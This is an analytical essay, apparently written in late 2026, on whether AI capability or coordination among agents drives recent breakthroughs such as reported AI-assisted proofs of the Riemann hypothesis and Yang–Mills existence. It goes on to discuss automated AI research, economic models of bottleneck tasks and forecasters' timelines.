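The strongest case for capability comes from mathematics. A mathematician could work with an AI system in much the same way in 2024 as in 2026, but no such pair proved the Riemann hypothesis until 2026. The models had improved enormously in between, so better models are the obvious explanation. OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, announced a month earlier, looks like a similar case. But people and earlier research also contributed a good deal to both proofs.

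### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the important zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. If they do, the number of primes below any large number stays very close to a standard estimate.

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had built on decades of research to raise the share of zeros known to obey the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6 percent to 67.2 percent. Scientific American reported that Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 copies of itself vet its approaches, while the staff did little more than encourage it. Anthropic did not expect these techniques to lead to a full proof.

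The full proof took a different route. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced it on November 20. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes his timeline, which begins on October 6 with a result from OpenAI and ends on November 16. The OpenAI result reminded Alpöge of a method that Sergei Stepanov had used decades earlier on a simpler version of the problem. Stepanov built a function with a repeated zero at every solution of an equation. Such a function can have only a limited number of zeros, counting repeats, so the more times the zero repeats at each solution, the fewer solutions there can be.

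Nobody knew how to do this for the original problem, because repeated zeros involve differentiation and there is no obvious way to differentiate whole numbers. Alpöge saw how two ideas worked together in a simplified setting and steered Claude toward the corresponding situation in the original problem. Claude then proposed chaining together many copies of a tool called a theta lift, each of which would replace one repeated zero. For a sum over the numbers up to $X$, it suggested a chain of $\sqrt{X}$ copies, or a thousand for the first million numbers.

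Alpöge says that he chose the direction but that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He also says he has little mastery of some of the mathematics the later steps depend on. His sense of where to look and Claude's knowledge of more fields than he knew both seem to have been important, but one successful collaboration cannot show how Alpöge or Claude would have done alone.

The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs. Alpöge has not disclosed how much computing he used, as Grey Enlightenment points out in *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026). But if Claude wrote all the code after October 6, it averaged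 about 380,000 lines a day, or more than four a second, not counting failed attempts, so many copies were probably working in parallel.

Lean makes such work easy to divide, because it can check each piece separately. The additional copies therefore don't need to be especially good at coordinating.

### What people added to the Yang–Mills proof

4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) recounts that Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down the type of theory named after them in 1954. Physicists use a quantum version to describe the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, but nobody had shown that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. On October 26, OpenAI announced a proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, along with a proof for quantum chromodynamics, the theory that also includes quarks.

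OpenAI's model produced the Yang–Mills proof in ordinary mathematical language on September 9 and the second proof on September 18, and the computer-checked versions were finished on October 16 (张, 2026, *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现*). The article credits "the model" and does not give a number of agents, but OpenAI was using large groups of agents at the time. On September 8 it had announced that 10,000 agents, directed by its mathematicians, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns equations for the flow of fluids (*AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Quanta Magazine).

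OpenAI asked a committee of five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, to examine the Yang–Mills proof. A computer can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that it is the theorem people wanted. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory it described was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction builds on.

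The experts were needed because they knew what a physicist means by "Yang–Mills theory" and who had built the earlier parts. That knowledge is harder to find in the literature than a theorem. The model was capable enough to produce the proof, but people had to agree on what it proved before others could rely on it.

### Noam Brown's estimate

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, estimated in September 2026 that coordination among agents accounted for less than 10 percent of recent frontier breakthroughs. This is an insider's judgment, made before either the Yang–Mills or the Riemann result was public. Some of the remaining credit belongs to human direction, earlier research and additional computing, so capability doesn't account for all the rest.

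The estimate may seem hard to reconcile with 10,000 agents, but a large group can succeed with very little coordination. Suppose that one agent has a 1 percent chance of proving a theorem. If 64 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^{64} \approx 0.47.$$

A proof checker can pick out the successful attempt, so the agents never need to communicate, and the gain comes entirely from having more of them. This works in mathematics because one correct proof is enough, however many attempts fail. A company shipping a product needs everyone's work to fit together, so Brown's figure is weak evidence of how much coordination matters there.

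Groups of agents sometimes help by communicating. For another proof, OpenAI's prompt told its model to delegate work to as many as 64 agents. Scientific American notes that combining communicating agents is a known way to reduce false proofs and invented references. But the mathematician Andrew Sutherland told the magazine that most of the prompt was meant to make the model put in enough effort, which means getting more out of one agent.

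Brown's low figure might also reflect how little agents have learned about cooperating. Developers can train a single agent by rewarding it when it solves a problem. But if a hundred agents share one reward, an agent that did nothing gets as much credit as the one that found the key step. If the agents' contributions all vary by the same amount, each agent accounts for only a hundredth of the variation in the reward, so developers need roughly a hundred times as many trials to learn which of an agent's actions helped. The agents also change as they learn, so a good way of working with a teammate may stop working. If these problems have simple solutions, the share due to coordination could rise quickly.

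### One model that knows every field

In March 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao said that solving the Riemann hypothesis would take either new mathematics or a link between two areas that nobody had connected. A single model has a large advantage at finding such links because it can be trained on the literature of every field. People have to specialize because there is too much for one person to learn, so they often need colleagues to supply the other half of an idea.

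The standard classification of mathematics has 63 main areas, which make 1,953 pairs. Someone who has mastered four areas covers six pairs, so a community would need at least 326 such people to have one person familiar with each pair. Covering every combination of three areas would take at least 9,928. These minimums assume that no two people cover the same combination. In practice many people specialize in the same combinations, so some links between areas remain unexplored until specialists happen to meet.

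Combining skills in one agent can raise competence even when no individual skill improves. In the 2026 model of coders and writers, a coder alone has a competence of 1.8 and a balanced team has 5. A single agent that scores 9 at both tasks has a competence of 9, although it is no better at either task than the best person.

A mathematician working alone with such a model would call it a more capable tool, while a university that had planned to hire three specialists would say it reduced the need for coordination. Both descriptions are correct, so capability and coordination partly overlap here.

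Capability and coordination merge only for knowledge that the model has. Mathematics is almost ideal, because people publish their theorems and a computer can test new ones. But even researchers rarely publish their failed attempts, and the model lacks local or tacit knowledge, such as a nurse's, unless somebody records it or an agent learns it by working on the ward.

When a model combines knowledge, people don't automatically learn it. Williams writes that the Riemann proof is still too long, broad and rough for anyone to tell whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere. Alpöge expects it to be greatly simplified. Other number theorists can already rely on the conclusion, but they have to understand the method to reuse it.

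### AI that speeds up its own improvement

The case for capability becomes much stronger if AI can improve AI, the feedback loop that Yudkowsky and Drexler both described. Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that each engineer's daily code contributions in the third quarter were more than 45 times the 2024 level, as Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. But code is a poor measure of research, and the GitHub data showed that most of the extra code did not lead to more releases.

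Anthropic gave a more informative figure in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models.

How much this speeds up research depends on the work AI does not do. Suppose research consists of many tasks that cannot easily replace each other, with an elasticity of substitution $\sigma$ below 1. If AI does a share $s$ of them in unlimited quantities and people do the others as before, output is multiplied by

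$$(1-s)^{-\sigma/(1-\sigma)}.$$

If the people who used to do the automated tasks move to the others and are equally good at them, the multiple becomes

$$(1-s)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}.$$

The table uses $\sigma = 0.5$, a value chosen for illustration.

| Share of tasks that AI does | Output if nobody moves | Output if people move to the other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
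| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |

If AI leads 26 percent of research tasks, even unlimited AI work on them would less than double research output. The true gain from these tasks is probably smaller because AI still needs supervision and can't do unlimited work, though it may help with the other tasks too. In the same model, the gains are enormous when AI does nearly all the tasks. A small speed-up today therefore doesn't rule out a very large one later, depending on whether the last few tasks can be automated.

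In the November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update* from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, all the authors say that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. Earlier, even the author with the shortest forecast had given only a 50 percent chance of this happening before 2029. They now see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research, so their forecasts depend heavily on a single company.

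Forecasters have recently been too cautious. Shortly before Alpöge's announcement, the forecasting site Metaculus predicted a solution to the Riemann problem around 2035, according to Mowshowitz. But a proof either passes the checker or fails, whereas a new training method may look good in a small experiment and fail in a large one. Testing it properly takes chips and time, and smarter researchers can only partly make up for a shortage of either.

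### When the slowest task limits growth

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply the same reasoning to the whole economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". In their model, machines improve quickly and people slowly, so growth accelerates as machines take over more tasks. But it accelerates so slowly that output is only about 4 percent higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and about 19 percent higher by 2060.

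Jones and Tonetti based these figures on the pace of past automation, and someone who expects rapid progress would object that AI is spreading faster. Machines took many decades to spread through factories, while Claude's estimated share of Anthropic's research rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. But an AI company is probably the easiest place in the economy to automate, because its work is already on computers and its staff know the technology better than anyone. Hospitals and builders are likely to automate at closer to the historical pace.

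Coordination is the weak link only where work is waiting for a handoff, a review or an agreement. Other weak links are physical. Cells take time to grow however well a laboratory is organized, and a shortage of chips limits a single researcher as much as a team. If capability stops raising growth because experiments are slow, neither side of the debate has identified the main limit.

*Genius on Demand* (2025), by the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, reaches a limit on capability by a different route. It divides knowledge workers into routine workers, who apply existing knowledge, and geniuses, who can create new knowledge at a cost that rises with distance from the nearest known answer. Routine workers guess fairly well close to a known answer and less well further away. While geniuses are scarce, they should mostly work at the edges of a field, not on gaps between known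 answers.

When AI supplies genius cheaply, human geniuses at first move to the questions furthest from existing knowledge, where their advantage over AI is greatest. If AI becomes nearly as efficient as human geniuses, it may eventually replace routine workers completely, because it can answer the questions those workers used to guess at.

This model involves no coordination, yet it implies that a genius is worth much more on some questions than on others. A genius could add little to the work of a pharmacist who already refills a standard prescription correctly 99 percent of the time. The Riemann hypothesis was at the other extreme, since 167 years of work had not settled it. AI's success there shows that it can answer very distant questions, but not how many jobs depend on them.

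### Where the forecasters expect the limit

Dwarkesh Patel, whose hypothetical firm of AI copies relied on both capability and coordination, has become more confident about capability. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change, and he wrote this a week before the Riemann proof became public. If he is right, human research ability will limit progress for only a few more years.

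Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published on November 27, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, even though the Riemann proof was already a week old. This fits Erdil and Barnett's 2025 argument about automated research, which holds that the limit is the range of work AI can do.

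In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its impact will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on progress in AI laboratories. They take automated AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results can be verified and its performance on open-ended ones.

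The mathematical results are what we would expect given that chasm, so they cannot show whether it will close. Williams raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. A wedding depends on what two families want, which they may never have told each other, and no checker can confirm that the plan is right. Patel would expect AI to get much better at such work by 2030. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, even an AI that could do it would have to wait for people and institutions to change how they work.
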